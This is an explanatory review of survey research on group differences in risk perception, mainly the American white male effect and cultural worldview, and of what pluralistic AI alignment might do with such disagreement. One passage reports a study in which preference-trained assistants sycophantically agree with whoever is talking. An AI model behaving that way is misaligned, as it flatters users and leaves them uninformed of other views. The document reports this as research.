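# Group differences in how people judge technological risk, and what pluralistic alignment should do with them

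## Risk perception, risk attitude and the choice facing pluralistic alignment

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is. Psychologists have measured it with surveys since the 1970s and found that it differs between groups within the same country. In the best-known case, called the white male effect, white men in the United States rate hazards lower on average than white women and nonwhite men and women do. Such differences matter to companies that build AI, because they train their models partly on people's judgements of which answers are good and which are harmful. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who study how to design AI systems for people whose values and judgements differ, need a way to handle disagreement about danger.

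### Five reasons for saying no

Suppose a regional health service wants to release an AI system that reads a patient's symptoms and advises whether to see a doctor. It asks the residents of two equally sized towns, Northside and Southside, whether it should. Most people in Northside say yes, and most in Southside say no. The service can't tell from the vote why the towns disagree, and there are at least five possible reasons.

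| Source of the disagreement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | Southside thinks the system will miss one serious illness in 100. Northside thinks one in 10,000. |
| What counts as harm | Both towns expect the same number of missed illnesses, but Southside also counts losing contact with a human doctor as a harm. |
| Risk attitude | Both towns think the system will save more lives on average than the present service, with a wider spread between good and bad years. Southside prefers the narrower spread. |
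| Exposure | Southside has no hospital, so a late diagnosis costs its residents more. |
| Trust | Southside remembers that the health service hid an earlier fault, and doubts that it would withdraw a failing system. |

Risk attitude here means how much uncertainty a person will accept for a given expected gain, with the probabilities held fixed. Exposure means how much a person stands to lose or gain if the danger occurs.

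Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. If the towns disagree about probability, at least one of them is wrong, and a trial of the system could show which. A trial could not show that Southside is wrong to value talking to a doctor or to dislike a wide spread of outcomes. If the towns differ in exposure, each can be right about its own, and a new clinic in Southside might change the vote. If they differ in trust, an outside inspector might change it. In practice the sources overlap. Someone who distrusts the health service will probably also expect more failures, so a researcher who asks only about probability will record the distrust as pessimism.

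Real disputes about AI have different sources depending on the topic. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI scientists and executives. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On human extinction and on jobs, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal beliefs. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

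Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that anyone wanted to measure, though he does not dispute the reductions in loneliness cited by Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a companion-chatbot company. Podcast guests are a poor sample of the public, however, and speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The result is better evidence about how prominent people argue than about why a town's residents vote no.

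### Measuring risk perception

Researchers usually measure risk perception with rating scales. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their method, which explains people's reactions to a hazard by the qualities they see in it, became the "psychometric" approach. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with a more varied group of 83 Americans, recruited online in 2013, and kept the original wording as far as they could.

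Some participants judged only the risks of the 30 items and others only the benefits. The risk group had to consider the chance of dying from each activity and ignore its benefits. Participants ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so the risk group gave a 20 to an item they considered twice as risky as the lowest. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each risk on nine seven-point scales: how voluntary it is, how immediate, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how controllable it is, how new, whether it kills one person at a time or many, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

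Ratings on the nine scales tend to be correlated, and two underlying factors account for most of the pattern: dread, and how new and poorly understood the risk seems. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors as the 1978 study and almost the same ranking of hazards, but dread mattered more than it had in 1978. Researchers on attitudes to AI have adopted these terms. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, treat AI as a typical example of a hazard that people see as new and hard to control.

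In the 2013 data, participants rated the risk of nuclear power at 64 on average and that of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The instructions had defined risk as the chance of dying. Participants may have misjudged the death tolls, or they may have let the thought of a single catastrophe influence a rating that was supposed to be about deaths in general, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

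A formula that Fox-Glassman and Weber use shows how much a single answer leaves open:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* stands for risk attitude, and a larger *b* means that a person demands more benefit for each unit of risk. In this example, all three residents see a benefit of 10 in the symptom checker. A Northside resident who sees a risk of 6 and has a *b* of 1 arrives at 10 − (1 × 6) = 4, and says yes. A Southside resident who sees the same risk but has a *b* of 2 arrives at 10 − (2 × 6) = −2, and says no. Her neighbour has a *b* of 1 but sees a risk of 12, and arrives at 10 − (1 × 12) = −2. The two neighbours say no equally strongly, the first because of her risk attitude and the second because of her risk perception.

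Perceived risk itself has several sources. A resident who rates the system 6 out of 7 for riskiness may think failure is likely, count more things as failure, live far from a hospital, or distrust the people in charge. The rating may also reflect *b*, since nothing in the question "how risky is this?" excludes it, and a person who hates uncertainty may well score any uncertain thing higher. A plain rating scale can therefore pick up all five sources at once.

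Better questionnaires measure some of them separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, has four questions about AI's benefits and another four about its risks, since a person can think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. In the survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents judged how severe a described risk was, how plausible it was, and how many people it would affect, and said separately whether they accepted it. Experiments can also vary the harm directly. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, which reports three experiments with Chinese internet users, the prospect of losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI most, followed by a loss of social welfare and then a conflict over technical ethics. Some of these effects depended on how much people trusted regulators.

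There is another reason to ask about trust separately. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults into four profiles by their answers about AI's risks. The more worried a profile's members were, the more serious they thought the dangers on their local roads were. But when respondents compared AI with human drivers, their answers tracked their trust in AI, and their level of worry was a poor predictor.

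### Measuring risk attitude

To measure risk attitude alone, researchers hold everything else constant. Beatrice Magistro and colleagues did this in a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). They offered respondents a choice between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classed anyone who took the sure sum as risk-averse. Respondents know the probabilities, the only possible harm is missing out on money, and they don't have to trust anyone to manage the risk. Differences in exposure can still affect their choices, since $1,000 means more to someone behind on the rent.

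The same survey asked people to rate from 0 to 10 whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, a mixed question of the kind described above. Women gave more worried answers than men. But men and women responded alike when the researchers described AI's job gains as guaranteed, and differed only when the gains were uncertain, which fits a difference in risk attitude. The researchers name exposure to harms such as job loss as a second cause.

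Gambles are only one way to measure risk attitude. Economists have traditionally studied people's choices, while psychologists have asked people to describe themselves (*How people know their risk preference*), and the two methods agree poorly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. These included ratings of people's own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they smoke, drink or do other risky things, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. If all the measures captured one trait, people who scored high on one would score high on the rest. But the average correlation was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and between different types of measure it was about 0.1 or lower.

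The tasks were also the least reliable type of measure. Only about a quarter of the variation between people on them reflected real differences rather than random error, compared with about 60% for self-descriptions. But reliability accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how well measures agreed, so noise is not the main reason for the disagreement. The tasks are also mostly about money. A group that prefers the sure $1,000 may therefore be no more cautious than others about a medical AI system, and showing that it is more cautious would require evidence from questions closer to that case.

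### Three kinds of pluralistic model

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers train an AI system to follow. One common method trains the system on people's choices between possible answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that this method implicitly fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They describe three other ways a model could handle disagreement. To compare them, suppose that 80% of Northside and 20% of Southside want the symptom checker, so that the region splits evenly, and that somebody asks a chatbot whether the release should go ahead.

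A model with *Overton pluralism* would present every reasonable view, including the case for release, the case against, and perhaps the case for a small trial first. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Popular support is a natural test for a view about what counts as harm, but an awkward one for a probability, because many people can share an estimate for which there is little evidence. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has.

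A model with *steerable pluralism* would answer faithfully from whatever perspective it is given. If told to speak for Southside, it would advise against release. But that instruction, like a rating, leaves unclear whether the model should adopt Southside's estimate of one missed illness in 100, or keep the best available estimate and adopt only the town's caution. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels encourage stereotyping, and advice against release would not represent the fifth of Southside who said yes.

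A model with *distributional pluralism* would give each answer as often as the population does. If half the population says yes, the model would say yes about 500 times in a thousand. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a patient who asks once gets a yes or no at random. A correct total can also hide large errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which a model gives 20% support for a group where it is 80%, and 80% for a group where it is 20%, yet the total is still exactly 50%. They conclude that developers must say whose judgements define success as well as which kind of pluralism they want. In the literature they classified, they found no eligible study of whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

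A model can pass such tests and still fail in conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that assistants trained on people's preferences tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. An assistant that does this tells a worried resident of Southside that the worry is justified and a relaxed resident of Northside that all is well. The answers look diverse across all users, but neither resident hears the other's view. In the paper's small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to follow the user and seldom changed position for a good reason.

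### Four ways to reach a decision

All three kinds of pluralism concern what a model says. The health service has to release the system or hold it back, and an AI agent acting for people who disagree is in a similar position. There are four broad ways to proceed:

- Aggregate: combine everyone's judgements by a fixed rule, such as an average or a vote, with each person counting equally.
- Weight: combine them by a rule under which some people's judgements count for more, for example those with the most to lose.
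- Deliberate: give people information and time to discuss the question in a structured way, and then ask for their judgements again.
- Let each person choose: have the system follow each user's own judgement, so that residents who want the symptom checker can use it and the others can go on seeing a doctor.

Researchers disagree about whether personalisation is a form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism with a single user as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because a system can predict one person's preferences well without representing the disagreement in a population. Personalisation also raises the question of which values the system should follow when a user's values change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model an assistant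 that gradually learns its user's values and also influences them. In their model, an assistant that learns slowly and has a strong influence pulls the user back towards their earlier values, even when circumstances have changed.

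## National surveys in which white men rated hazards lowest

The choice between these approaches matters more when groups' judgements differ more. The best-known American evidence of how much they differ is a telephone survey from the winter of 1992–93. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports the answers of 1,512 English-speaking people across the country, about half of those the interviewers tried to reach.

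The interviewers asked how much risk each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public, and respondents could answer almost none, slight, moderate or high. The hazards included nuclear power, air travel, cigarettes, alcohol, radon in homes and the thinning of the ozone layer. Flynn and colleagues scored the answers from 1 to 4 and averaged each person's 25 scores into an index. All but 23 people stated their race or ethnic background.

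| Group | Respondents | Average index | Share of the group among the 370 lowest scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 616 | 2.8 | 40% |
| White women | 659 | 3.1 | 15% |
| Nonwhite men | 97 | 3.1 | 16% |
| Nonwhite women | 117 | 3.3 | 6% |

White women rated all 25 hazards significantly higher than white men did, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. Nonwhite women also rated all 25 higher than white men did, and nonwhite men rated 20 of them higher. But nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress, which the men rated lower. Flynn and colleagues concluded that white men differed from everyone else, and that the gender gap found in dozens of earlier studies existed mainly among white people.

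The second conclusion is weak because the survey included so few nonwhite people. To be statistically significant, a gap between groups of about 100 has to be roughly two and a half times as large as a gap between groups of over 600. Nonwhite women scored about 0.2 higher than nonwhite men on the index, compared with a gap of about 0.3 among white people, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The nonwhite sample also combined 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian respondents. All of them had to speak English, so Flynn and colleagues thought they might resemble white respondents more than the nonwhite population as a whole does.

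The gap between white men and everyone else is modest. On average, white men rated the hazards just below "moderate" and the other groups rated them just above it. Whether a respondent was a white man accounts for about 11% of the variation in the index, so a developer who used race and gender to predict one person's judgement of risk would often be wrong.

### The 246 low-rating white men

Some white men rated the hazards as high as anyone did, so Flynn and colleagues looked for the ones who were lowering the group's average. They removed white men one by one, starting with the lowest score on the index, until the average of those who remained matched the average of all women and nonwhite men. This removed 246 men and left 370. They then compared the 246 with the other 1,243 respondents.

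| | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Have a household income above $50,000 | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Are politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Trust the experts and engineers who run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Think society may impose a very small risk without consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
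| Oppose letting residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |
| Oppose public votes on issues such as nuclear power | 28.5% | 16.7% |

The 246 men were also more likely to say that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights, and less likely to say that technology was destroying nature. Flynn and colleagues describe them as people who trust institutions and prefer not to give citizens power over risk management. This description is fair as a comparison, but it exaggerates how unusual these men were. More than half had no degree, fewer than half trusted government and industry, and most did not oppose public votes.

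The procedure can't show that the 246 are a distinct type of person who accounts for the whole effect, because almost any group with a lower average contains a subgroup whose removal closes the gap. Suppose five men score 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and everyone else averages 3.1. Removing the lowest three leaves two men who average 3.1, so 60% of the men appear to account for the gap, even though the five scores are evenly spaced.

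The same thing happens with a large sample. Suppose white men's scores formed a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's, but shifted down by about 0.7 standard deviations, the gap in this survey. White men would then tend to give slightly lower ratings, without any separate type of white man existing. The procedure would still remove about 44% of them, close to the 40% that Flynn and colleagues removed. A distinct group may exist, but the evidence for it would have to come from the shape of the distribution, such as a second peak at the low end.

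Another problem is that the comparison group included 124 women and nonwhite men who scored in the same low range as the 246 white men. If those 124 were also unusually trusting of experts, then trust goes with low ratings in general, and we learn little from it about white men in particular. Flynn and colleagues do not compare the two sets of low scorers.

Later papers usually put the low-rating group at about 30% of white men. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) gives that figure, as does a 1999 paper by Finucane and Slovic quoted in *the white male* (Gelman, 2005). *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) gives around one-third. But the counts in the June 1994 manuscript, 246 of 616, work out to 40%. The article was then in press, and Flynn and colleagues changed it before publication. The manuscript's abstract gives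 217 nonwhite respondents, while the published abstract gives 214. They may also have redrawn the low-rating group, which would explain the lower figure, but that is a guess. The exact share matters little, since it depends on the size of the gap in a given survey. When researchers repeated the procedure on a survey from 1997–98, it removed 48% of white men.

### A larger nonwhite sample

That later survey was a better test because the interviewers made extra calls in areas where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. In *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) analysed 672 white and 520 nonwhite respondents' answers about 19 hazards. Finucane and colleagues had used the same data four years earlier, so the two papers count as one replication.

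White men again gave the lowest ratings, on 18 of the 19 hazards. The exception was motor vehicles, which white and nonwhite men rated about equally. But this survey had more than twice as many nonwhite respondents as the earlier one, and it found a gender gap among them too. Nonwhite women rated 10 of the 19 hazards significantly higher than nonwhite men did, whereas the same statistical test had found a significant difference on one of 25 hazards in the earlier survey. A stricter test leaves two of the 10 significant. Nonwhite women also rated 11 hazards higher than white women did. Satterfield and colleagues conclude that nonwhite women are also atypical, with unusually high ratings, though they stand out less than white men do.

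The category "nonwhite" also conceals differences. Black and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than the men of their own group on 13 of the 19 hazards, but Asian women did so on only five. According to Kahan and colleagues, Finucane and colleagues found that Asian men resembled white men in their perception of certain risks. Kahan and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Palmer in which Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks lower than white women, Taiwanese-American women, African Americans and Mexican Americans did. If that result is general, white men are not the only group that gives low ratings, even within the United States. The evidence is thin, though, because the 1997–98 survey had only 101 Asian respondents and a 33% response rate in the Asian part of the sample.

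Surveys in other countries have found a gender gap, although they can't test the American racial pattern. In *A Study of the Perception of Health Risks among College Students*, a survey in China, women rated nearly every hazard higher than men did. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026), women in Germany and Greece rated the risk from radio-frequency fields, which mobile phones emit, higher than men did, even when asked to assume that people took precautions. But gender accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the answers, while the respondent's country accounted for about 12%.

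The gender gap is also clearer for some hazards than for others. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) cite a review of research on environmental risks by Davidson and Freudenburg, who found that women rated nuclear power and radioactive waste higher than men did but did not differ significantly from men on other risks. Compared with that finding, a gap on all 25 hazards is unusually broad.

### Biology, caregiving and knowledge

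Flynn and colleagues cited the apparent agreement between nonwhite men and women as evidence against biological explanations. If women rated hazards higher because they give birth or are physically more vulnerable, the same gap should appear in every racial group. The larger survey weakens this argument, since Black and Hispanic women tended to give higher ratings than men in those groups. Biology alone still does not easily explain the results for Asian women, and it does not explain the difference between white and nonwhite men at all.

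The idea that women worry more because they more often care for children and relatives has the same limitation. Kahan and colleagues point out that there is no reason to think Black men are more disposed to care for others than white men are, yet Black men's ratings are closer to women's. Caregiving might still explain part of the gender gap while something else explains the racial gap, though much of the research looks for a single explanation of both.

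Lack of technical knowledge, another suggested explanation, does not seem to account for the whole gap. The best evidence is a study by Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, cited by Flynn and colleagues, in which women who were physical scientists rated the risks of nuclear technologies higher than their male colleagues did. The gap also extends to alcohol and AIDS, where technical knowledge seems irrelevant. Respondents with more education did give lower ratings in the 1997–98 survey, but race and gender still predicted ratings when Satterfield and colleagues controlled for education, income, age, politics and church attendance.

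Researchers have found a similar result for illness. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism* (2016), Black Americans expressed more concern than white Americans about cancer, HIV and diabetes. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, income, type of residence and whether the respondent knew someone with one of the diseases in the study.

### Power, trust and vulnerability

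Flynn and colleagues preferred an explanation based on power. They suggested that white men may see less risk in the world because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from ...". Women and nonwhite men have less control over technologies and gain less from them, and may therefore see more danger. The 246 low raters' greater trust in experts and industry fits this account, but Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that their survey could not fully test it.

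The explanation combines several of the reasons Northside and Southside disagreed. A person with little power may be more exposed to harm, benefit less, or distrust the people in charge. Finucane and colleagues found a more complicated pattern of trust than the first survey had suggested. White men were more willing than others to accept small risks being imposed on society, but their trust in the institutions that manage risks was qualified, and they had a stronger preference for managing risks themselves.

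Satterfield and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They measured vulnerability with six questions about discrimination, a sense that one's world is falling apart, missing out on economic growth, lack of control over health risks, personal health and the quality of medical care. Half of the nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. The researchers also measured belief in environmental injustice with four statements, such as that minority communities lack the political influence to keep hazardous facilities out.

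People who often felt discriminated against rated all 19 hazards as riskier than people who did not. The differences were largest for hazards such as stored nuclear waste, chemical manufacturing and lead, and small for motor vehicles and having several sexual partners. This fits the explanation based on power fairly well, because individuals have some control over how they drive and almost none over where a company stores nuclear waste.

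Satterfield and colleagues then looked only at respondents with high scores for both vulnerability and injustice. White men in this category rated hazards about as high as the other groups did. But there were only 34 of them, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

A regression on the whole sample supports a more cautious conclusion. It estimates how strongly each characteristic is related to the risk ratings when the others are held constant, with 0 meaning no relationship. When race and gender were the only characteristics included, the estimates were 0.22 for race and 0.28 for gender. Adding measures of vulnerability and injustice lowered them to 0.10 and 0.24, so these measures account for about half of the racial gap and about a seventh of the gender gap.

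White women's ratings are the hardest to explain by differences in power. Their average vulnerability score was 2.05 on a four-point scale, only slightly above white men's 1.96 and well below nonwhite men's 2.24. Their views on environmental injustice were also close to white men's. Yet they rated hazards much higher than white men did. Either the six vulnerability questions don't measure the kinds of vulnerability that matter to women, as Satterfield and colleagues think possible, or most of the gender gap has another cause.

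High risk ratings may lead to high scores on both attitude measures as well as the other way round, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. One of the six vulnerability items is "I have very little control over risks to my health", and a person who sees danger in pesticides, tap water and power plants is likely to agree with it. Someone who thinks hazardous facilities are very dangerous also has an extra reason to want the government to keep them away from minority communities. Kahan and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which people's preferred form of social order shapes both their trust in industry and their view of its dangers.

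### Exposure to pollution

A simpler possibility is that nonwhite Americans report more risk because they face more of it. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents and about 65% of nonwhite respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. However, the main questions were about risks to the American public, and a person's own neighbourhood should affect those judgements only indirectly. When Satterfield and colleagues asked about some of the same hazards as risks to "you and your family", the pattern was similar.

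Researchers have looked for the effect in heavily polluted places, where white men presumably have more reason to worry. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, studied residents of "Cancer Alley", an industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. White men and Black women there were at opposite extremes and accounted for most of the differences by race and gender. Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, found that white men were also more accepting of environmental risks around Mobile Bay and the Gulf of Mexico, where authorities had warned people about eating local fish.

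Satterfield and colleagues report, however, that one study, by Greenberg and Schneider, found no gender difference among people who lived in neighbourhoods with several hazards. A polluted region is much larger than a neighbourhood, and exposure can vary widely within it, so a proper test needs an estimate of exposure for each home.

Chakraborty, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, ran such a test in Houston, using a 2012 telephone survey of 586 households in an area with more than 400 chemical plants. Respondents said how serious a problem air pollution was in the urban area and how much they worried about its effects on their household's health. The researchers combined the two answers into one score, then matched each address with government estimates of the extra cancer risk from industrial pollution and from traffic.

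Before any adjustment, Black residents scored 0.53 higher than white residents, or about half a standard deviation. After the researchers adjusted for both kinds of exposure, past illness, gender, age, home ownership and socioeconomic status, the gap was 0.39. The gap between Hispanic and white residents fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Because the researchers made all the adjustments at once, we can't tell how much of either change came from exposure alone.

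Exposure probably contributed little. People with a higher estimated risk from industry worried more, but only slightly. A resident whose risk was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.06 higher. Estimated risk from traffic made no significant difference. The strongest predictor was whether someone in the household had suffered an illness that the respondent blamed on air pollution, and blaming pollution for an illness is itself partly a judgment about risk.

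White men again had the lowest scores of any group in Houston, but women scored clearly higher than men only among white respondents. With other factors held constant, white men scored −0.50 and white women −0.13, Black men scored 0.25 and Black women 0.11, and Hispanic men and women scored almost the same. A fixed difference between men and women would not explain this pattern, nor would the idea that women always feel less powerful than men.

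Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the remaining gap between Black and white residents confirms that pollution is unequally distributed. That does not follow, because they had already adjusted for estimated exposure, and the main sign of unequal exposure should be that the gap shrinks after this adjustment. They also suggest, more plausibly, that Black residents may be responding to a history in which Houston's landfills, incinerators and factories were put in Black neighbourhoods. The exposure estimates cover only cancer risk at a person's current address, so they leave out asthma and any pollution at earlier homes. The industrial estimates also rely on companies to report their own emissions, so a resident who distrusts those companies has reason to think the real risk is higher than the official figure.

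## Surveys that explain the gap by cultural worldview

Vulnerability and beliefs about injustice left most of the gender gap unexplained. Kahan and colleagues argued instead that certain views about how society should be organised are associated with low risk ratings, and that white men rate hazards lower because more of them hold those views. The idea comes from an older theory about why people fear some dangers and ignore others.

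### The cultural theory of risk

In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, asked how people decide which dangers to guard against, since nobody can worry about all of them at once. One of their examples, retold in The New York Review of Books, is a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried about and acted against only lightning, infertility and bronchitis.

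According to Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk, people pay attention to dangers that help justify their preferred way of life. Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that once people believe an activity harms everyone, they have a reason to restrict it and blame whoever does it. Someone who thinks big companies make society unequal will therefore find it easy to believe that a factory is poisoning the river, while someone who admires business will find it easy to doubt this.

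Scientific disagreement leaves more room for this kind of selection. *Risk and Culture* (2016), a handbook chapter about the book, gives the example of hormesis, the theory that some substances toxic in high doses are beneficial in low ones. Some environmentalists see the theory as part of a conspiracy by the chemical and nuclear industries.

Douglas had already classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is the extent to which rank, sex, age and similar categories determine what a person may do. "Group" is the extent to which people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. The theory predicts that individualists will doubt claims of environmental danger because those claims justify restrictions on markets. It predicts that people who favour hierarchy will also doubt them, because the claims imply that the people in charge have failed. Egalitarians and people with a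 strong sense of community are expected to accept them readily.

### Two scales for measuring worldviews

In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, published the first survey tests of the theory, using separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. According to Kahan, respondents quite often scored high on scales that were supposed to be opposites, and the theory makes no clear prediction about a person who is both hierarchical and egalitarian. Kahan and colleagues avoided this problem by using two scales, each running between opposite extremes. A person's position on the two scales defines their cultural worldview, or preferred form of social order.

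| Scale | Statement from the first end | Statement from the second end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical to egalitarian | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualist to communitarian | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

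Respondents say how strongly they agree with about 16 statements for each scale, and the researchers average the answers. For some analyses, the researchers also split the sample at the median of each scale, which produces four groups. (The 2005 draft calls communitarians "solidarists".) The group labels are relative to the sample. The average respondent in 2004 scored slightly towards the egalitarian end, so some people classed as hierarchical probably rejected more hierarchical statements than they accepted.

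Hierarchical individualists, the group that matters most for the white male effect, fit the original theory poorly. Douglas and many other cultural theorists expected people in that position to be fatalists, who think there is no point in trying to reduce risks. Kahan admits he never understood why they expected this. He describes a rancher who resents outside interference but runs a household and a workforce in which everyone has a fixed place. Such a man would dismiss global warming and might worry a lot about social deviance.

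### Race, gender and worldview in the 2004 survey

Between June and September 2004, interviewers telephoned 1,844 American adults, including 242 extra Black respondents added to make racial comparisons more reliable. The sample contained 519 white men, 707 white women, 153 Black men and 254 Black women. Among white men, 49% were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. In contrast, 58% of Black men and half of Black women were egalitarian communitarians, compared with 20% of white men.

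The interviewers asked whether pollution was a serious risk to public health, whether global warming was a serious danger to the planet, and whether living near a nuclear power plant was dangerous. Kahan and colleagues averaged the three answers, so that higher scores meant more concern.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical communitarians | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
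| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Among egalitarian communitarians, the four groups gave almost the same ratings, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Among hierarchical individualists, white men's ratings were much lower than the other three groups'. White people's ratings also varied far more by worldview than Black people's, which hardly varied across the table.

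The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each statement had four answer options, and people who strongly agreed with all three could not score any higher, so the scale may have understated differences between the egalitarian groups. White men on the hierarchical side of the median probably held stronger hierarchical views than Black respondents on the same side, which would widen the gap there. The hierarchical individualists included only about 12 Black men and 28 Black women.

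A later post by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, says there is no white male effect among hierarchical communitarians or, for environmental risks, among egalitarian individualists. The 2005 averages don't support this, because white men in both groups gave significantly lower ratings than white women did.

### What changes when worldview enters the regression

Kahan and colleagues then ran several regressions. The first included race, gender, age, income, education, appetite for thrills, political ideology and party. The second added the two worldview scales. Another replaced the scales with a marker for hierarchical white men, whether individualist or communitarian. The table converts the draft's coefficients into approximate points on the rating scale.

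| Model | Women higher than men by | Black respondents higher than others by | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal characteristics and politics | 0.18 | 0.07 | 21% |
| The same, plus both worldview scales | 0.14 | 0.03 | 27% |
| The same as the first, plus a marker for hierarchical white men | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24% |

Before any adjustment, Black respondents scored about 0.3 higher than white respondents. The first model, which included party, ideology and the other characteristics, reduced the gap to 0.07, so these characteristics accounted for most of it. The remaining gap was no longer significant once the model included worldview. But party and ideology may themselves reflect worldview, so we can't separate their effects from those of worldview.

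Controlling for worldview shrank the gender gap only from 0.18 to 0.14. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013) argues that this is the wrong test of the theory, which predicts that the size of the gap depends on worldview. In a traditional hierarchy, men gain status from authority in industry and government, while women gain it mainly at home. An attack on industry therefore threatens hierarchical men more than hierarchical women.

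To test this, Kahan and colleagues added interaction terms, which let the effect of worldview differ between men and women. Men's concern about the environment did fall faster than women's as they became more hierarchical. As the researchers had predicted, the corresponding interaction for individualism was not significant. Including both interactions left the share of variation explained at 27%, so they help explain who differs from whom but do not noticeably improve predictions of individual ratings.

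Kahan and colleagues overstated the result of the last model in the table when they concluded that hierarchical white men account for all of the race and gender variation in the sample. The marker takes about two-thirds of white men out of the comparison but leaves in all the hierarchical women, who pull the women's average down. A fairer comparison uses egalitarians of both sexes. Among white egalitarians, women still scored about 0.14 higher than men, roughly half the gap of about 0.31 among white hierarchists.

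The survey also can't show whether worldview explains why Asian men, one of the most puzzling groups in the earlier research, sometimes give risk ratings as low as white men's, because its racial comparisons are only between Black and white respondents.

### Guns and abortion

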